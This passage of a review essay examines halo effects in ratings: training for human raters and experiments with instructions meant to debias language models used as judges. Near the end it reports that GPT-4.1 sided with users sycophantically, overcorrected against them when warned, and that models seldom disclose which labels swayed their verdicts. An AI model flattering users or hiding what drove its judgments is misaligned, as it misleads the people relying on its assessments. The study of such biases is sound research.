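| Motivating the subordinate | 5.77 | 2.29 |

The first manager was good at some things and mediocre at others. A student who believed the trainer's remark and gave him 6 on every scale would be wrong by 1.12 points on average, and would do better to spread the scores. The second manager was poor at everything. A student who gave him 2 on every scale would be wrong by only 0.47 points on average, even though five identical scores look like a clear case of halo. If another student remembered the trainer's advice that "people are not typically all good or all bad", looked for something to praise, and gave him 1, 3, 2, 4 and 2, the average error would be 0.99 points, about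 twice as large.

The same thing can happen across a whole set of ratings. In the simple model of halo, where two criteria correlate at (*r* + *h*) / (1 + *h* + *e*), the correlation falls if the general impression has less influence (a smaller *h*) or if random error grows (a larger *e*). The average squared error of a score is *h* + *e*. The table compares these two ways of lowering the observed correlation to the true correlation, *r* = .50.

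| Invented case | *h* | *e* | Correlation between criteria | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.25 | .57 | 0.75 |
| Raters rely less on the impression | 0.25 | 0.25 | .50 | 0.50 |
| Raters spread scores at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | .50 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the general impression influences the scores as much as before and the scores are less accurate, even though both kinds of training look completely successful when judged by the correlation alone.

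The model also helps explain what William Cooper called the halo-accuracy paradox. In four studies he compared in 1981, ratings with more halo tended to be slightly more accurate. Careless raters add random error, which lowers both their accuracy and the correlation among their scores. So if raters differ mainly in how careful they are, the careful ones will seem to have more halo.

In *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, Murphy and Balzer (1989) combined ten studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of only .05 between measures of rating errors, including halo, and measures of accuracy. They found no conditions that changed this relationship. A fall in between-criteria halo is therefore poor evidence that ratings have become more accurate.

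A method of reducing halo effects should reduce the halo shift without making the ratings less accurate by an independent standard, such as the scores of an expert panel. Lost accuracy is easiest to see in ratings made without the cue, because they contain no bias from the cue whose removal could offset the loss. The accuracy test should include the average distance from the experts' scores as well as the correlation with them, since a warning that only makes a rater harsher would leave the correlation unchanged.

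### Teaching a shared standard

Frame-of-reference training teaches raters what good, average and poor work look like on each scale and gives them practice in applying that standard. Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 because error training had produced inconsistent results, according to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024).

Pulakos compared error training with what she called accuracy training, a similar programme in which the trainer went through the five scales and gave examples of behaviour at each level. The students then rated the same two practice films, discussed which of the manager's actions justified each score, and received feedback on their accuracy. The 108 students were divided into four groups of 27, which received error training, accuracy training, a combination of the two or no training, and then rated six other managers.

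In the table, excess correlation is how much the correlations among a student's scores exceeded those among the true scores, after a standard transformation of both. The last column is converted back from transformed averages.

| Training | Excess correlation | Average distance from true scores | Correlation with true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .50 | 1.33 | .68 |
| Error training | .05 | 1.22 | .77 |
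| Accuracy training | .40 | 0.92 | .84 |
| Both | .11 | 1.06 | .77 |

Error training removed nearly all the excess correlation, but the scores were hardly closer to the true ones than those of untrained students, and the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings can have the right amount of correlation overall and still be wrong for particular managers. Accuracy training left most of the excess correlation in place but produced the most accurate ratings by both measures, so an employer who judged the programmes by halo alone would have mistakenly chosen error training.

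Error training significantly improved the correlation between the students' ratings and the true scores, which means that students were better at telling which managers did well on a given scale. Its effect on accuracy therefore depends partly on the measure, so these results do not support a general claim that error training makes ratings worse.

Adding error training to accuracy training did seem to make the ratings less accurate, as their correlation with the true scores fell from .84 to .77. The average distance from the true scores also grew, but not significantly. Several students who had received both kinds of training told Pulakos that they had deliberately spread out their ratings to "avoid the errors", though they would have preferred to rate some managers more uniformly. Having to absorb twice as much material in the same 90 minutes may also have made these students less accurate.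 The experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

Accuracy training improved ratings on only three of the five scales. Pulakos suggested that those three described behaviour more concretely. A shared standard is harder to teach when the scale is vague. For example, a top score for developing the subordinate called for specific suggestions, such as enrolling in a course, while a top score for rapport called for a "warm and supportive" manner.

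Later reviews support frame-of-reference training, but with a smaller benefit than first estimated. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined earlier studies of four kinds of training and their effects on halo, leniency and accuracy. In *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019) report that the effect of frame-of-reference training on accuracy was *d* = 0.83 in that review and 0.50 in the updated one, *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012). If accuracy follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen trained rater would be more accurate than a randomly chosen untrained one 72% of the time by the first estimate and 64% by the second. The update deserves more weight because it included over four times as many studies.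 Roch and colleagues found that the benefit varied with the measure of accuracy.

Rosales Sánchez and colleagues conclude from earlier literature that reducing bias through error training can lower accuracy, depending on what the training emphasises. In their own experiments, with 85 students and 42 employees, they measured knowledge of biases separately from rating skill. Groups that had learned about rating errors scored higher on a true-or-false test about biases. But people whose training combined error training with practice in observation and a shared standard came closest to experts' ratings of an employee's main tasks. The combination did better than its parts, unlike in Pulakos's experiment, so teaching raters about errors does not necessarily undermine the other training.

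Results from medical schools are less encouraging. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of examiners who watch students perform clinical tasks. Most attempts to align the examiners' marking used frame-of-reference methods. Some attempts brought modest gains in reliability or accuracy, while others changed little or made examiners harsher. In a 1980 study, 18 examiners marked films of students examining patients and marked them again two months later. Their agreement did not improve significantly, even in a subgroup that received two and a half hours of training in between. Where training helped, the benefit seemed clearest for borderline performances.

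Frame-of-reference training has often made ratings more accurate, though not in every study. The studies that measured accuracy did not measure the training's effect on a halo shift. A clear standard might make raters rely less on a general impression, but the students in Pulakos's accuracy group still showed a good deal of between-criteria halo. To measure the effect on a halo shift, an experimenter could tell half of the trained raters and half of the untrained raters that a manager has a poor record, then have all of them rate the same film.

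### Changing the order of the criteria

Raters have less to do when the procedure is changed than when they are warned, because they do not have to detect or correct their own bias. Hyunwoo Kim (2020), in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect*, tested one such change with 11 novice raters in South Korea. After training, they scored 30 essays by Asian learners of English on content, organisation, vocabulary and language use, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Each rater scored all the essays three times, at least a week apart, with the criteria in standard, reverse and random order. The screen showed one criterion at a time, and raters could not go back to change a score.

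Kim concluded that the random order slightly reduced halo. To explain this, he suggested that a score may influence the next one more when the two criteria are closely related, as content and organisation are. A random order often separates such pairs. But his measures of halo gave inconsistent results.

| Measure | Standard | Reverse | Random | Least halo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between criteria | .76 | .79 | .74 | Random |
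| Variance among one essay's scores | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.59 | Standard |
| Distinct levels of difficulty among criteria | 4.68 | 4.36 | 6.44 | Random |
| Raters classed as showing halo | 4 | 2 | 3 | Reverse |

Kim relied mainly on the third measure, an index of how clearly the scores distinguish hard criteria from easy ones. A higher value suggests less halo, and the index is similar to the sign of halo that Eckes and Jin looked for. Even the small advantage in the first row depends on how the correlations are averaged. The published figures match averages of transformed correlations, but a plain average gives .73 for both the standard and the random order. With 11 raters and 30 essays, differences this small are weak evidence that order matters.

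The difference was larger between the novices and the four experienced teachers who had scored the same essays earlier. The teachers scored only one criterion per session, with at least a week between sessions, much as a model does when it receives a separate request for each criterion. Their scores correlated at about .40 on average, compared with .74 or more for the novices. The gaps between sessions may have reduced the influence of one score on the next, but the teachers also had more experience, and Kim's tables may not average over the same number of raters for both groups. Having novices score one criterion per session would separate the effect of the procedure from that of experience.

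Kim did not compare accuracy across the three orders, so even a clear fall in halo would not have shown that the ratings had become more accurate. The teachers' scores could have served as the standard. If the random order had brought the novices' scores closer to the teachers', the lower correlation would have been a real improvement. Scores further from the teachers' would have suggested that the changing order only made the novices less consistent.

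## Warnings and debiasing instructions given to language models

An instruction to reduce bias in a language model can be a single sentence in the request, which takes far less effort than a workshop for human raters. Researchers have tried many such sentences, mostly on biases other than halo effects. None of the experiments below measured a halo shift both with and without an instruction, so they are only indirect evidence about halo effects. They are still relevant because ignoring an author's reputation is much like ignoring an earlier score or a fake citation. In each case, the model has to answer as if something in the request were absent.

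### Warnings that name the bias

Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested two instructions that other researchers had developed for online workers. The awareness prompt read "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias", with the name of the bias changed for each test. The social prompt told the model to answer "according to how you believe the majority of people would answer". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared pairs of answers that 16 language models had given to 50 questions, making 12,000 comparisons for each bias.

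The halo effect was not among the six biases. Five were preferences for an answer because of its position (order bias), its length (verbosity bias), a claim that most people prefer it (bandwagon effect), a label marking it as the model's own (egocentric bias) or an irrelevant remark about its author (attentional bias). The sixth, compassion fade, was a change in verdicts when real model names replaced invented ones.

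The awareness prompt worked best against the bandwagon effect. In that test, one request included a sentence such as "80% of people believe that System Star is better", and a second made the same claim for the other answer. The table shows the proportion of pairs in which the model followed the supposed majority both times, which would be .25 if it chose at random.

| Added instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
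|---|---|---|
| None | .524 | .214 |
| Awareness prompt | .260 | .142 |
| Social prompt | .955 | .255 |
| Request for a reason | .368 | .165 |

The awareness prompt halved the score for GPT-3.5 and cut GPT-4's by a third. The social prompt, which in effect recommends following the majority, made the bias much worse in GPT-3.5 but had little effect on most of the other biases. The score ignores pairs in which the model chose against the majority both times, so it would fall whether the awareness prompt made a model independent or contrarian.

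Attentional bias is the closest of the six to a halo effect. The researchers added remarks such as "System Star likes to eat apples and oranges", but liking fruit is neither favourable nor unfavourable. GPT-4 followed the remark in only 0.7% of pairs, with or without the awareness prompt, so there was almost no bias to remove. The test with real model names could have detected a halo effect from a famous developer, but its scores measure preference for a position, not a name.

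A longer warning had a large effect on a bias that is closer to halo. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 500 pairs of answers to factual questions, one true and one false. Another model had rewritten the false answers to include invented citations and the true ones in casual language. In one pair, the true answer was that nothing in particular happens to a phone left charging past 100%, and the false one cited a made-up 2021 paper reporting that such phones die.

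The warning described authority bias as a tendency to favour answers with academic sources or scholarly language. It continued "Do NOT penalize an answer for lacking citations or sounding unsure", and ended with an instruction to judge only the factual content. In another condition, the model received no warning but criticised its own verdict and then reconsidered it. The table shows how often each model chose the true answer.

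| Model | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The standard prompt already included an instruction to "avoid any potential bias", so the improvement came from describing the bias in detail. With the warning, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided 62 of the 106 errors it made without the warning and, judging by the totals, made three new ones.

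This is the most encouraging result for anyone writing an anti-halo instruction, because the appearance of scholarship had altered judgments of whether an answer was true. However, the plain answer was correct in every pair, so a warning that only made the models favor answers without citations would raise accuracy as much as one that improved their judgment of the content. Yin and colleagues could separate these effects by also testing true answers with citations and false answers without them. They did not report accuracy on the answers before rewriting, so some of the errors may come from gaps in the models' factual knowledge.

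Similar warnings about six other biases had less effect. Across the 21 combinations of seven biases and three models, performance rose in 13, fell in 7 and stayed the same in 1. Many of these changes were under two percentage points and could be due to chance.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used an instruction even closer to an anti-halo warning, because it concerned whether poor writing lowers marks for content. The grading prompt included the sentence "Do NOT penalize for grammar, spelling, punctuation, or writing style", but both models still showed statistically significant bias, with effects ranging from medium to very large. Determining whether the instruction reduced the bias requires a comparison with the same grading without the instruction. The paper attributes the remaining bias to associations in the models' weights that a prompt cannot fully override,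 but a better prompt might still overcome it.

### Telling a model to disregard an earlier score

Some automated systems send an answer back for revision when its score is too low, then ask a model to score it again. The earlier score may remain in the new request. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether it affects the new one. They used 20 answers of moderate to good quality, rated from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Eight models scored each answer under three conditions:

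1. With no history, the request contained only the task, the answer and the scoring guide.
2. With a revision note, it also described the answer as a revision.
3. With an earlier score, it described the answer as a revision and added an attempt number and a score, which the researchers had drawn at random from 0 to 3.99.

The answer itself never changed. The total effect is calculated in the same way as a halo shift:

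total effect = (mean rating with the earlier score) − (mean rating with no history).

It is also the sum of two steps, from no history to the revision note and from the revision note to the earlier score. The second step does not isolate the effect of the score, because it also introduces the attempt number.

The total effect was reliably negative for seven of the eight models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet (−0.71 points) and GPT-4.1 (−0.41). The exception was Llama 3.1 8B (−0.01). Claude passed 22 percentage points fewer answers when it saw an earlier score, and GPT-4.1 passed 14 fewer. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this anchoring, the influence of a number on a later estimate, and did not set out to study halo effects. An earlier failing score could also create an unfavourable impression of the answer, so the two biases are hard to separate in this study.

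The researchers then tried two instructions with GPT-4.1 on one summarisation task. One told the model to analyse the answer step by step and evaluate each criterion separately before scoring. The other was a warning that included "Disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata" and "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment". Each average below comes from 100 ratings when the model was shown no history, or 400 when it was shown an earlier score.

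| Added instruction | No history | Earlier score | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning raised the average rating by about a quarter of a point both with and without the history, so the gap between the two averages barely changed. Without the no-history ratings, the warning would have seemed to recover half of the points lost to the history. The test therefore needs ratings with and without the history, each with and without the warning. Step-by-step analysis raised the rating only when there was no history, so the gap grew. Perhaps seeing a failing score led GPT-4.1 to list faults consistent with that score in its analysis, but the experiment did not test this.

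The warning changed how GPT-4.1 used the earlier score. Without the warning, the new rating rose by 0.27 for each point in the earlier score. If that relation is roughly linear, an earlier score of 1 lowered the rating by about 0.8 points, and one of 3.9 lowered it by less than 0.1. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, and any earlier score lowered the rating by about 0.46. The warning therefore seems to have raised the ratings of answers with a very low earlier score and lowered the ratings of those that had almost passed.

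A penalty that does not depend on the number looks more like a negative halo from knowing that the answer had failed before than like anchoring. It could also be a reaction to the extra block of text. A request with an irrelevant number in the same place would help distinguish these explanations. All of these ratings are of one answer, so the pattern may not hold for others.

The same warning worked better on a classification task. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 commercial messages into three categories, such as compliant and prohibited, with and without seeing a wrong label from an earlier check. Without the warning, seeing the wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the label, though the margin of error allows for a remaining effect of about five points in either direction. Of the 163 messages that the warned model classified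 correctly without the label, it still switched 7 to the wrong label after seeing it, compared with 17 of 167 without the warning. Step-by-step analysis gave no clear improvement.

One possible reason for the difference is that a category can be plainly right or wrong, while a rating of 4.0 is about as defensible as one of 4.4. A slight bias would therefore be enough to change the rating but not the category. Rating and classifying each text in a large set could test this explanation.

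### Advice to be careful

Some instructions ask for better judgment without mentioning the bias. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested three of these on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The models read six simplified Polish criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. The evidence presented last was incriminating half of the time and exonerating the other half. An earlier experiment had used the same cases with 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

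People's ratings were about 1.3 points higher when the incriminating evidence came last, although the order should not matter. The difference was about 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. This is an order effect, not a halo effect, but in both, the judgment changes while the evidence stays the same.

One prompt instructed the model to act as an impartial legal expert. Another instructed it to take its time and reason carefully, and a third added that it should be ready to justify its rating with details of the case. The table shows how much each prompt changed the order effect.

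| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal expert | −0.19 | +0.03 |
| Careful reasoning | −0.32 | +0.07 |
| Justification | −0.16 | +0.39 |

Only two changes were statistically significant. Careful reasoning reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32, or about a fifth, and the justification prompt increased GPT-5.2's by 0.39, nearly doubling it.

The prompts also failed to reduce the influence of a model's own earlier rating. GPT-4o's final ratings were 0.7 to 1.3 points higher when it had already rated the defendant halfway through the case, and no prompt reliably changed this. With GPT-5.2, the expert and justification prompts increased the influence of the earlier rating. The bias from an earlier rating is closer to between-criteria halo, where one score can affect the next.

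These results are only weak evidence that a specific warning would fail, because none of the prompts told the models to disregard the order. The models also had to reply with only a number, so GPT-4o could not write out any careful reasoning before answering. Each prompt produced 720 ratings per model, but they all concern the same six cases, so the effects may differ for other cases. Bessis and colleagues did not give these prompts to people, so the experiment cannot show whether people or models benefit more from such advice.

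### Setting a target for the ratings

Rilke and Sliwka gave a model a much more precise instruction. They asked GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index from 1 to 5. One prompt used ordinary labels, from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding". The other tied each score to a fifth of the group, from 5 for the best fifth to 1 for anyone "among the worst 20%".

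Under the instruction, about 100 chief executives, the bottom fifth, should have received a 1. The model gave a 1 to one person (0.2%) and a 2 to another 3.4%. When it rated chief executives in groups of five, it gave a 1 to four people (0.8%). A random group of five has about a two-in-three chance of including someone from the bottom fifth (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67), so the small group size does not explain why the model gave so few 1s. The instruction raised the average rating from 3.41 with the ordinary labels to 3.57, although following it exactly would have given 3.0.

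This bias is leniency, a tendency to rate everyone too high. A halo effect might contribute to it, since the heads of famous companies have impressive reputations, but the experiment did not vary reputation. Rilke and Sliwka suggest, but did not test, that the model learned its leniency from public writing about business leaders, which tends to be positive.

The model may also have avoided the bottom category because the prompt gave only a name and a company, which was too little information to identify poor performers. But this alone doesn't explain why the ratings leaned upwards, since the lack of information should have kept the model away from the top category too.

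The same kind of instruction worked much better when the request included material to judge. In another experiment, Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini rate job applications that they had made better or worse. When it rated five at a time, its scores came fairly close to the target distribution. In a third experiment, it rated online workers from imperfect but objective data about their output. Human raters had been lenient when they knew that a worker's bonus depended on the rating, but the model was not, and mentioning the bonus made no difference to its accuracy. So an irrelevant consideration that sways people sometimes does not affect a model's ratings, even without an instruction to ignore it.

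### Why instructions can fail

The most obvious explanation is that the cue stays in the input. A language model computes each word of its answer from everything in the request, including a sentence it has been told to ignore. An experimenter can test how much this matters by comparing answers given under the instruction with answers to a request without the cue.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) makes this comparison for race and gender. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B answered yes or no to 65 questions about people, such as whether someone should get a loan or a promotion. The researchers measured the log odds of "yes". At 0, both answers are equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. The table shows the average distance between a model's answers and its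 blind answers, which it gave when the request did not mention race or gender.

| Request that mentions race and gender | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| "Do not discriminate based on race or gender" | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| "Please IGNORE all gender and race information" | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Question about what it would decide if it didn't know | 9.24 | 5.46 |
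| Redacted copy in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, but this does not mean that every instruction increased discrimination. The blind requests contained none of these instructions, so the distances also include any general effect of the wording, such as making "yes" more likely for everyone. Differences between demographic groups are a better measure of the remaining bias, because the instruction is the same for all groups. These differences mostly shrank, but both models still favoured Black people under the first three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of them.

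To test the redacted copy, the researchers showed the model the full description, then a version without race or gender, and told it to consider only the second. Differences between groups were no longer detectable, but the answers were still far from the blind ones. This suggests that earlier information can affect an answer even when a clean copy is available. The extra turns of conversation might also have affected the answers, which the researchers could check by running the same conversation with a description that never mentioned race or gender.

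Like human raters, a model may be unable to tell how far a cue has moved its judgment. Christian and Mazor tested this by asking models what they would have decided if they had not known the person's race or gender. The correct reply is the answer the model gives when that information is withheld, and replies were further from it under this instruction than under any other. Marioriyad and colleagues found that models rarely mention the labels that change their verdicts. This is consistent with poor self-knowledge, but a model could also detect an influence and not report it.

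Researchers still disagree about how much self-reflection can help. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* argues that prompts fail against deep-rooted biases because models have limited ability to self-reflect, and proposes a separately trained bias detector. Yin and colleagues found that self-criticism improved on the standard prompt in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. But it corrected only 28 of the 106 errors that Claude Opus 4.6 made after the fake citations. The model often recognised that a citation was false but still judged its original choice unbiased, reasoning that the answer was relevant to the question. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it told the model to report bias only with clear evidence and to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased.

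Overcorrection is well documented. Christian and Mazor also had models take sides in 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about cleaning, and swapped which side belonged to the user. GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side by 9.3 points of log odds on average. When the researchers told it not to be "sycophantic or biased in my favor", it favoured the other side by 5.9 points. Similarly, a recruiter who warned a model not to be impressed by a famous employer on a résumé could cause it to penalise applicants who had worked there.

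A warning might also draw the model's attention to a cue it would otherwise have ignored, but none of these experiments isolated that effect. Some of Yin and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, at least for self-criticism. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the true answer over the one with fake citations 84.4% of the time when its instructions named authority bias, and 80.8% when they mentioned only "any systematic bias". A proper test would use a cue that hardly affects ratings on its own, and compare a warning that names it with a general instruction of the same length.

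### Removing the cue before rating

A cue cannot affect the rating if the model never receives it, but removing it completely is difficult. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for sending a rewritten request to a fresh copy of themselves, which could not see the original conversation. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in only 24% of cases. Its rewritten requests never stated the person's race or gender, but a third still revealed gender through pronouns.

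The researchers then did the redaction themselves and showed each model its blind copy's answer. Both models usually adopted that answer. Their decisions were closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and they no longer significantly favoured any demographic group. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 accepted the blind verdict 79% of the time overall, 83% when it supported the user and 76% when it did not, so some of the bias returned at the last step. An employer can avoid this by using the blind rating directly instead of passing it back to a model that has seen the cue.

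Removing a cue works well when it is separate from the work, like a photograph, an author label or last year's rating. It is harder when other details carry the same information, as when a hobby suggests an applicant's sex, and harder still when the cue is part of the work. A grader cannot delete clumsy grammar from an essay without rewriting it, and the rewritten version may be clearer than what the student wrote. In such cases, an instruction to ignore the cue may be the only practical option, but *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* suggests that a good deal of bias can remain despite the instruction.

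Removing earlier scores or an employee's record can also discard useful information. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that seeing earlier scores can help human raters when individual ratings are noisy, and an employee's record is fair evidence about ability. An employer who needs to consider both the report and the record can have the model rate the report without the record, then combine that rating with the record using a fixed weight. The record then affects only the judgment of ability, and by a known amount.
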